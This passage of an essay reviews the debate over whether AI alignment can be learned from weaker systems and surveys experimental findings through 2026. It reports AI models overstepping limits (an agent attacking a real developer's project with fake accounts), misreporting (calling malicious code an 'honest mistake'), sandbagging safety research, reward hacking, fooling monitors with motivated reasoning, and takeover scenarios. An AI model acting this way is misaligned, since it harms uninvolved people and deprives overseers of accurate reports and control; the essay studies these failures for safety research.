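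He pointed out that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding neural networks that they could not yet meet. But he worried that nothing would force companies to do this work, because they could build valuable products without solving alignment. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had much less effect on the scientific one.

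He also doubted that methods would ever have to handle one large jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent, with each stage only slightly different from the last. He considered evolution a weak comparison because nobody steered it, and preferred animal breeding. He thought that if people had carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would probably have succeeded across the present range of human behaviour. He expected the process to break down eventually, but far beyond current human abilities.

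Yudkowsky's guess about deception did not trouble him much, because he thought researchers could create and study deceptive behaviour early. If they failed to solve deception, they would already have lost, whatever other problems it concealed. Solving it would let them go on to study those problems.

Christiano expected AI to provide useful help before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also did not expect systems to conceal their abilities for long, because training favours those that do impressive things. He expected people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one could design molecular machines.

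Later events have mostly supported Christiano's view of how quickly AI would improve itself. AI has taken over research at the leading companies task by task, and METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, well before any system could overpower humanity. It is less clear whether alignment research has sped up as much. Companies profit directly from more capable models, so they have a stronger reason to use the added AI labour for capability research than for alignment, which is the institutional problem Christiano described.

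He concluded that people mostly did not know how hard alignment was. He called several of Yudkowsky's claims "wildly overconfident" and thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts shutdown was little evidence that nobody could find one.

### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He questioned whether people would learn enough from weak systems, but denied ever having said that experience with them was useless. *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather "all sorts of information" from them.

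He used the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992, to explain the difference. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics. But NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. Without the earlier experience, the mission would have failed much sooner, but that experience was not enough to prevent the failure.

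His other example is the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers built to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so nobody could send another update to repair the damage. An AI company that relies on retraining to fix a faulty model runs a similar risk if the fault makes the model resist retraining.

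Viking 1 had by then worked on Mars for six years, so a first attempt can succeed when engineers understand what they are building. Yudkowsky replies that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space. This is true, but the argument is then about how much developers know, which experiments can improve, rather than how many attempts they get.

The essay drew more than a hundred comments, many about whether Christiano had misrepresented Yudkowsky. One reader checked the original texts and rated his summary "25% strawman". Another made the more important point that the two sides disagree about how much lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and that the essay does not establish this. A third noted that the essay argues only that alignment could be extremely hard, which is a much weaker claim than that disaster is nearly certain. Yudkowsky's defenders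 answered that he gives his reasons for near-certainty elsewhere. Those reasons are the claims about goals and training in *AGI Ruin*, and the disagreement depends on them.

The essay also denies that MIRI ever thought mathematics could prove an AI safe. That is hard to reconcile with the proof of friendliness Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, even given the conditions he attached to it.

### Goertzel and the founders of Mechanize

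Goertzel's 2025 review of the book, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, repeats an objection he had made 15 years earlier. He agrees that nobody can rule out extinction but sees no rational basis for concluding from this that "everybody dies". He argues that an AGI's values will depend on its architecture, who controls it, and what work it does while it is learning. His team is building a system, Hyperon, that he hopes will be capable of reflection and moral agency. He believes language models lack the structure needed for human-level AGI.

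He offers two pieces of evidence that intelligence and good values tend to go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and humans extend their compassion more widely than other mammals do. Developers have also influenced the values of language models through training. The animal comparison is weak, because mammals raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion even if intelligence plays no part. The language model results are better evidence, but Yudkowsky also expects weak models to respond to training.

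A reader of the review pointed out that the book's claim covers only current techniques. If Hyperon works as differently as Goertzel says, the book does not predict that it will kill anyone. Goertzel's defence of Hyperon may therefore be compatible with Yudkowsky's opinion of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems Goertzel also considers the wrong kind. They still disagree about a ban, which Goertzel thinks would push development towards the least scrupulous builders.

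Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, defend the current techniques. Their main objection is that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never foresaw, and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the suspicion that AI is hiding its motives to the suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison people, and say that both are possible but implausible without specific evidence.

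They also reject the analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child. A person raised where everybody thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

S.K. quotes the whole essay and answers it point by point. S.K. responds to the point about the absence of plots by arguing that no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. answers the point about upbringing by noting that many people break the sexual rules they grew up with. S.K. disputes the essay's claim that AI misbehaviour looks human rather than alien, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals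 and urged users to post messages about it online.

The Mechanize founders are right that consistency with the behaviour of weaker systems is not evidence for a theory about superintelligence. But their optimism has the same problem. If two theories predict the same good behaviour from every system that people can still control, researchers cannot use that behaviour to determine which theory is right about the systems people can't control. The parts of Yudkowsky's argument that concern training are easier to test because researchers can check them on existing models. If he is right, models should often pursue the score instead of the purpose behind it, and penalties should sometimes teach them to hide this.

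Training can change any connection in a network, but this control also leaves open whether safety must be right on the first attempt. Developers choose the changes by looking at the model's outputs, so they can control its behaviour precisely in the cases they examine but have much less control over the reasons for that behaviour.

As in 2010, some people doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain but are still very worried. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. S.K. would not accept a 20 percent chance of genocide for an 80 percent chance of utopia.

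### One threshold or several

The book describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through many levels of power in between, much as Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot conquer the world. They expect intermediate AIs to sometimes resist control and fail, and people to learn from these attempts. Language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of gradual correction.

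Yudkowsky replies that events can be gradual and still too fast. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion after another, but the French could not rebuild their defences between battalions. As a reader of *Irretrievability* noticed, the example works because fortifications take far longer to build than an army takes to arrive. What matters is whether people can understand and repair a fault before the next substantial increase in ability. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a repair that takes a year will be ready for models with horizons about

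2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

times as long as those of the model in which people found the fault.

An AI's behaviour may also change suddenly while its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose it wants to take over, would gain G by succeeding and would lose L by failing. If w is its chance of winning, it should try when

w × G > (1 − w) × L, or w > L / (G + L)

An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly. An AI that has nine times as much to lose as to gain waits until its chance of winning is 90 percent. Until then people see perfect behaviour, and its first attempt will probably succeed. If it has only a ninth as much to lose as to gain, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it anyway, it tries at 10 percent and will probably fail, which gives people a useful warning.

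Another reader asked whether the AI would also get only one try at a takeover, and so would probably fail. Someone answered that winning a war only requires making fewer mistakes than the other side, and doubted that people would respond to a failed takeover with lasting protection against the next one. Another commenter thought the kind of failure mattered most. A model that cheats on its tasks or handles new situations clumsily can do harm without trying to seize power, and people can recover and learn from that.

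Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose earlier comment on Christiano's post had become part of the argument, proposed dropping the idea of a single critical try. He thinks each level of AI ability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially lower that chance. In his view, this continues until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the danger properly.

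Several thresholds are not automatically safer than one, since people have to survive all of them. A commenter observed that if the risks are independent and the tries never stop, the risk has to fall faster than 1/n. Suppose the first try carries a risk of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving N tries is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

which is 10 percent after nine tries and keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance after nine tries is 55 percent, and it never falls below half. Learning from each step helps greatly, but only if people learn quickly enough.

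Some AI, or group of AIs, will almost certainly be the first that could defeat humanity, so Yudkowsky is right that a critical try exists. The evidence for gradual progress makes it less likely that this system will be very different from its predecessor, but it does not rule out that the system will act differently once it can win.

### What a careful project should do in each case

If there is a sharp threshold and few lessons learned below it apply above it, a project can test its models thoroughly, publish its methods and treat its critics fairly, and the conditional risk will still be close to 1. The careful choice is to stop below the threshold, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Being ahead of less careful rivals helps only if the leader can use its position to stop them too.

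If there are many smaller thresholds, a careful project can lower the risk at every one by increasing ability in small steps, looking for faults at each, and waiting until it understands and has repaired them. A company that does not leave time for repairs loses this advantage, even if its models improve smoothly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested pausing at about the level of AGI, where a failure might produce something like a new criminal organization, bad enough to teach people a lesson but not to wipe them out. That would need the agreement of every leading country, including China. Stopping there may also be hard because, as a commenter on *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* noted, an AI able to do research on its own may quickly produce something far beyond human ability.

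A project has to act without knowing which case it is in. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. With a sharp threshold, its conditional risk is 90 percent whatever it does. With many smaller ones, the risk is 50 percent if it is careless and 10 percent if it is careful. Its overall conditional risk is then

careless: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

careful: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

Careful development is well worth the effort, but it leaves a risk that hardly anyone would accept. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that Yudkowsky is right, and the project can reduce that part only by learning more before it continues.

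### Christiano's warning of November 2026

By 2026 Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, led safety work at the US government's AI testing agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November, speaking for himself, he opened a series of three lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the risk is meaningful even in the next six to 12 months, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

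His first reason is that training teaches models to seek high scores, and some cheat to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it instead. In the next step of his reasoning, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a system comes to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. He does not think any of the available remedies is reliable yet, including RLHF, which he told reporters "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).

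He points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control, which are large differences. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the warning seriously but lists several ways the escalation could stop short of a takeover. For example, an AI might get its reward and have no interest in controlling anything else.

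Christiano's second reason is the speed of AI progress. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Christiano's expectations for very powerful AI as relatively modest, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Christiano now gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and says his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress. In his second lecture, he argued that AI did more for mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026) reports that he thinks the same could happen in machine learning. He also cited a test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that models completed under 2 percent of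 these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40 percent.

His estimates have changed quickly. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He stresses that all such numbers are subjective. They are consistent with one another, since he thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip", and half of a one in three chance is about 17 percent.

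Someone who shared Christiano's view of progress but Yudkowsky's view of alignment would put that figure near 33 percent. The two men therefore disagree much less about the danger of the next year than about the theory. Christiano still believes that the odds depend on how people develop AI, and Mowshowitz finds the dangers Christiano describes remarkably similar to those he might have described in 2016. The biggest change is in how much time Christiano thinks is left for experiments to work.

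He now wants companies to slow down until their security and risk management are good enough to let them stop when it matters. They need good security because a company may have to hold back a dangerous model for months. If somebody steals it during that time, the company will be in a close race with a developer less able to make the model safe.

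## 2022–2026: What experiments on working models have taught

More time for experiments helps only if people learn something from them that makes the next model safer. A result supports learning by building if nobody could have reached it by reasoning alone, it led to a remedy, and the remedy kept working in later, more capable models. Researchers have had capable language models to study since 2022, so there are now results to judge by these criteria.

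### Training from human feedback

RLHF was the first widely used safety method to come from experiments rather than from a theory of friendliness. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They adjust it until the scores predict people's choices according to the formula

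P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, for example, people should choose A about 88 percent of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers with high scores.

Training a model on human feedback avoids a problem that Goertzel raised in 2010, because nobody has to define a good answer precisely. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Hibbard did not need a working language model to suggest, by 2006, that people's expressions of agreement should correct a machine, but only an experiment could show how well the idea worked. Companies still use human feedback on models far more capable than those of 2022.

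Experiments also revealed the method's weaknesses. The reward model only imitates people's judgement, and a model trained too hard against it produces answers that score well but are worse. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. People also like to hear that they are right, so models learn to flatter them. Yudkowsky had described this kind of failure in his example of a network that learned to recognize smiles. He was right that a learned stand-in for human approval would diverge from actual approval, but in chatbots the problem has been mild enough for developers to manage.

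### A bad habit that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took well-behaved models and trained them further on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned the task but also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways when people asked them about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

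Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so extra training or flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The models apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant. An assistant that slips flawed code into a trusting user's program is acting maliciously, whereas giving such code to someone who wants to study it is helpful.

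Yudkowsky, a theorist, warned that training might teach a model more than its developers intended, but his warning gave no reason to expect that a few bad programming habits would make a model hostile in conversation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they read the test questions, before any narrow training, and could partly predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to spot the danger before training, but only with a capable model to examine.

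It takes very little to cause the effect. Researchers often train a model by adding a small correction, called an adapter, to one of its tables of numbers. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a table W to

W + b × aᵀ

where b is a single column of numbers and aᵀ is a single row. If the table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but the adapter has only 10,000 to adjust. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, which researchers have found in many families and sizes of model. The good behaviour that companies train into their models is evidently easy to dislodge.

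The most encouraging remedy is to stop training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) checked models repeatedly during training and found that the broad misconduct appeared late, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated the misconduct and kept an average of 93 percent of the performance on the task. They concluded that developers can avoid the problem with good training practice.

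Their results with medical data were less reassuring. Stopping training early kept models truthful in only 67 percent of cases. Larger models also tended to show more emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.90. If this trend continues, the problem will grow as companies build larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning schedules for one narrow task and found no run that was better aligned and learned the task equally well. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because early stopping gives up some performance. But a company that wants the last 7 percent of that performance has a reason to keep training.

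By November 2026 researchers had tried several other remedies for emergent misalignment, including limits on how far an adapter may change a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that these reduce the problem without eliminating it, and that its cause is still disputed. Some remedies only hide the problem, as in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), where models given common interventions could behave well on ordinary tests but badly when something in the context triggered the misalignment.

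An invented example shows how easily a developer could miss this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of conversations that contain a certain trigger, and one conversation in 1,000 contains it. A test of 500 ordinary conversations would catch the model misbehaving with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

If the company then released the model and people held a million conversations with it every day, about 200 of those would go wrong.

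### Cheating that led to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic studied a case closer to commercial practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat for reward in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their products, and then misbehaved in other ways too. A faulty scoring system is enough to start this, even if no developer intends it.

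*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same result from a separate experiment. The model's misalignment scores rose clearly at about the time it began reward hacking, and did not rise in the training runs where it never learned to hack.

The most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training prompts an instruction that explicitly justifies the cheating. The model still learns to cheat, but it does not learn to associate cheating with defying its developers, much as Betley's models learned nothing harmful from code presented as educational. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, models trained this way scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

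The experiment also tested a second remedy that ought to have worked for the same reason. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents to convince it that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief, expressed it under direct questioning, defended it in debate and against hostile prompts, and took a more positive view of its own cheating. Yet when the model learned to cheat, the misconduct still spread. Someone reasoning without experiments would probably have expected both remedies to succeed or both to fail, so this is a good example of something people could learn only by building and testing.

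Inoculation prompting works, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), by tying the bad behaviour to an unusual prompt that the model should not meet in normal use. A user who writes something similar might therefore bring the behaviour back. The paper instead proposes labelling training examples according to how they are evaluated, so that the model can learn from weak feedback how to behave under stronger oversight. Its two experiments were small by design and showed only that the approach can change behaviour in useful ways.

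Whether progress against cheating has carried over to later models depends on the measure. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports rates of cheating on tasks done by operating a computer through its screen. When the prompts told the models not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 20.6 percent, and Mythos Preview 3.8 percent. In a broader audit of about 2,300 sessions, Mythos Preview improved on essentially every measure of safety.

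But the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the same models would continue partly finished sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and it often tried to disguise what it was doing. Opus 4.7 never continued. A model can therefore become much more honest in one respect while becoming less trustworthy in another, and an average over many tests may hide this.

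### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well AI models could break into computer networks. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see their full abilities. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, an AI agent had acted against real people and organizations without permission, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

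The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), after the permitted methods failed, the model concluded that the target got its software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It picked out a project there belonging to a developer with no connection to the test. It then evaded the website's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

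Another programmer looked at the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached its limit on text output. The developer never accepted the code, and the investigators found no real harm.

The test was partly at fault because the instructions for some exercises mistakenly prohibited the network that the model needed for the intended solution. AISI no longer allows internet access in such tests by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Isolation should keep working with later models as long as they can't escape the test environment, because it doesn't depend on the models being well aligned. But companies sell agents for jobs that require the internet, so they can't rely on isolation outside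 the laboratory.

### Replaying the attack

To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI rebuilt the situation with simulated tools and no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model writes summaries for itself when the full record no longer fits in its context window. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue working, and in others they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

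After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was not part of its task, but when it continued working, it attacked anyway. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12 percent). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

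Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said the attack would hurt someone. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the developer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly bad argument like this one. Every instance they found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not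 explain them.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They could not confirm the motive because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model and had to rely heavily on its written reasoning. In many of the attacks, the models never considered the possibility of real harm.

Anthropic had found a similar bias when it investigated four earlier incidents involving its models. It explained in September that the instructions in those tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it. Claude therefore had some reason to think its targets were not real. AISI's replays show that Mythos 5 could continue without such a reason.

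This bias makes monitoring harder. Many companies use one AI to read another's reasoning and report anything suspicious, but the monitoring AI may accept a plausible excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the misconduct in an earlier incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July attack immediately. Both statements may be true, since a company can have several monitors and some misconduct is more obvious.

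### Whether newer models behave better

In Anthropic's own replays, which started from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. According to XenoSpectrum, models that recognized the harm early were less likely to attack, but they almost never stopped once they had begun.

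AISI also wrote 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the July attack was an isolated case. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and when it refrained, they looked at why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
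| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |

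Why a model refrains from attacking matters as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude would attack more often, and the next two OpenAI models did attack more often.

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, as supporters of learning by building would hope. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2 percent of its runs.

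A simple calculation shows how much test awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks at a fixed rate. If Mythos 5 recognized 2 percent of the tests, its rate in the others was about

60% / 0.98 ≈ 61%

A model with the same tendencies would have to recognize more than 98 percent of the tests to attack in only 1 percent of runs. If it recognized half of them, it would attack in about 31 percent of runs. So if the newer models often failed to recognize the test, they must have improved in other ways too. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 percent of the time, far more often than its written reasoning would suggest.

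AISI had a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so the 32 percent figure may overstate what the model would do to real people. AISI still counts the attacks as misconduct because they exceeded the model's instructions even within the simulation. Events in July showed that a model can be wrong about what is simulated, so developers would be unwise to excuse misconduct because the model said the situation wasn't real.

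UK AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it and published its findings in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The filters that normally block such attacks were off during the test, so attacks should be rarer for ordinary users. But knowledge of the Mythos 5 incident, public since 4 August, did not prevent another company from producing a model with the same fault.

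Models increasingly recognize tests and show less of their reasoning, which makes all evidence of this kind weaker.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could reduce this dependence on behaviour. Researchers can see how active each simulated neuron in a network is, but they have found it much harder to work out what the activity means.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first looked for one neuron per concept, such as a neuron for cats, and failed to find them. In 2023 they made progress by looking for combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs, so it could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

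Methods that had worked on tiny networks did poorly on real ones, disappointing early hopes that they could be used to read an AI's thoughts. Different teams found different combinations in the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any text that inspired awe, or to something unrelated. When researchers tried to use the combinations for practical purposes such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did as well.

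One of those simpler methods is the linear probe. A researcher records a model's neurons while it processes many texts about cats and averages the results. With three neurons, the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number and adds up the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) gives

0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70

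while (0, 0.9, 0.1) gives only 0.035, so the first text is probably about cats. The same calculation can look for signs of deception, but only if the researcher has reliable examples of a model deceiving someone.

These setbacks led some researchers to change their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its methods by whether they help with safety problems in current models. He was influenced in part by Anthropic's use of interpretability to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests. This use is promising because models' ability to recognize tests makes AISI's results hard to interpret.

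In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the original hope was roughly right. He estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if one treats their positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers this result important but thinks some reactions went much too far. Knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing what a model will do, just as a person can know every word in a law without knowing how a court will apply it.

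Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction on 3 December, when Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this for its own activity, and says such techniques make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Monitors based on these tools already run on the company's products, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

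Interpretability is the clearest example of research that needs working models, because a network must exist before researchers can map it. The research has produced useful tools, but it has not yet given developers a way to inspect an AI's algorithms and see whether it is lying, an ability Kruel took for granted in 2012.

### Whether safety improves apart from capability

Scores on safety tests can improve even when safety research isn't working. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

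Some of that correlation is harmless, because a model that understands instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes. But Bostrom had warned that greater intelligence makes a weak AI safer and a strong one more dangerous. A benchmark whose scores rise automatically with capability does not show when greater intelligence starts to add danger. *Safetywashing* recommended that researchers define safety goals they can separate from general progress.

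AISI's 100 exercises come closer to such a measure. OpenAI's three models became more capable from one release to the next, and their rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. Anthropic's rate rose from 8 percent to 60 percent with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. Capability alone cannot explain both patterns, so how each company trained its models probably made a difference, even if part of that difference was an ability to recognize tests. This supports the view that care affects the outcome, and it is evidence against the hope that models would become safe simply by becoming more intelligent.

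OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting imaginary obstacles on safety projects. They gave it matched programming tasks, describing them as safety research in some trials and as capability research in others. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra satisfied about 10 percent of the hidden requirements in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. The fault had not appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol.

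Astra may not have been trying to sabotage anything. Marcus Williams suggested that it found the tasks suspicious and did not want to refuse openly. That would be an understandable mistake, because safety researchers often ask models to write deceptive prompts or build misbehaving systems. Whatever the motive, safety research would gain less from AI than capability research. If AI doubled the pace of capability research but helped safety research only 10/16 as much, safety research would speed up by a factor of 1 + 10/16, or about 1.6. Christiano's hope that AI would greatly accelerate alignment work depends on finding and fixing faults like this one. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged it as misalignment, and the company found it only because researchers using the model for safety work became suspicious.

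### How far the results support learning by building

Experiments have revealed things that nobody had worked out beforehand. No theory of friendliness predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile, or that telling a model it may cheat would contain the damage while a sincere belief in cheating would not. People who want theory to come first could answer that these findings aren't a theory, but the findings give theorists something definite to explain.

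The July attack also fits the expectation that weak systems will fail in public first. The AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Mythos 5 instead made a clumsy attack that a stranger saw through, and researchers spent months studying the record. People could survive and examine this failure, which meets two of the conditions for learning from early systems. The attack is weak evidence about a model that does plan ahead, because such a model would have given researchers no attack to study.

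Yudkowsky's more testable predictions have been fairly accurate. Models do pursue high scores at the expense of what the score is meant to measure, and some remedies hide misconduct without removing it. A little training can undo a model's good behaviour, which supports his expectation that repairs would be shallow. But he expected the worst failures to come from goals that differ from people's in ways nobody can see. The failures researchers have found so far look more like an excessive determination to finish the job, which developers can at least measure and try to train away.

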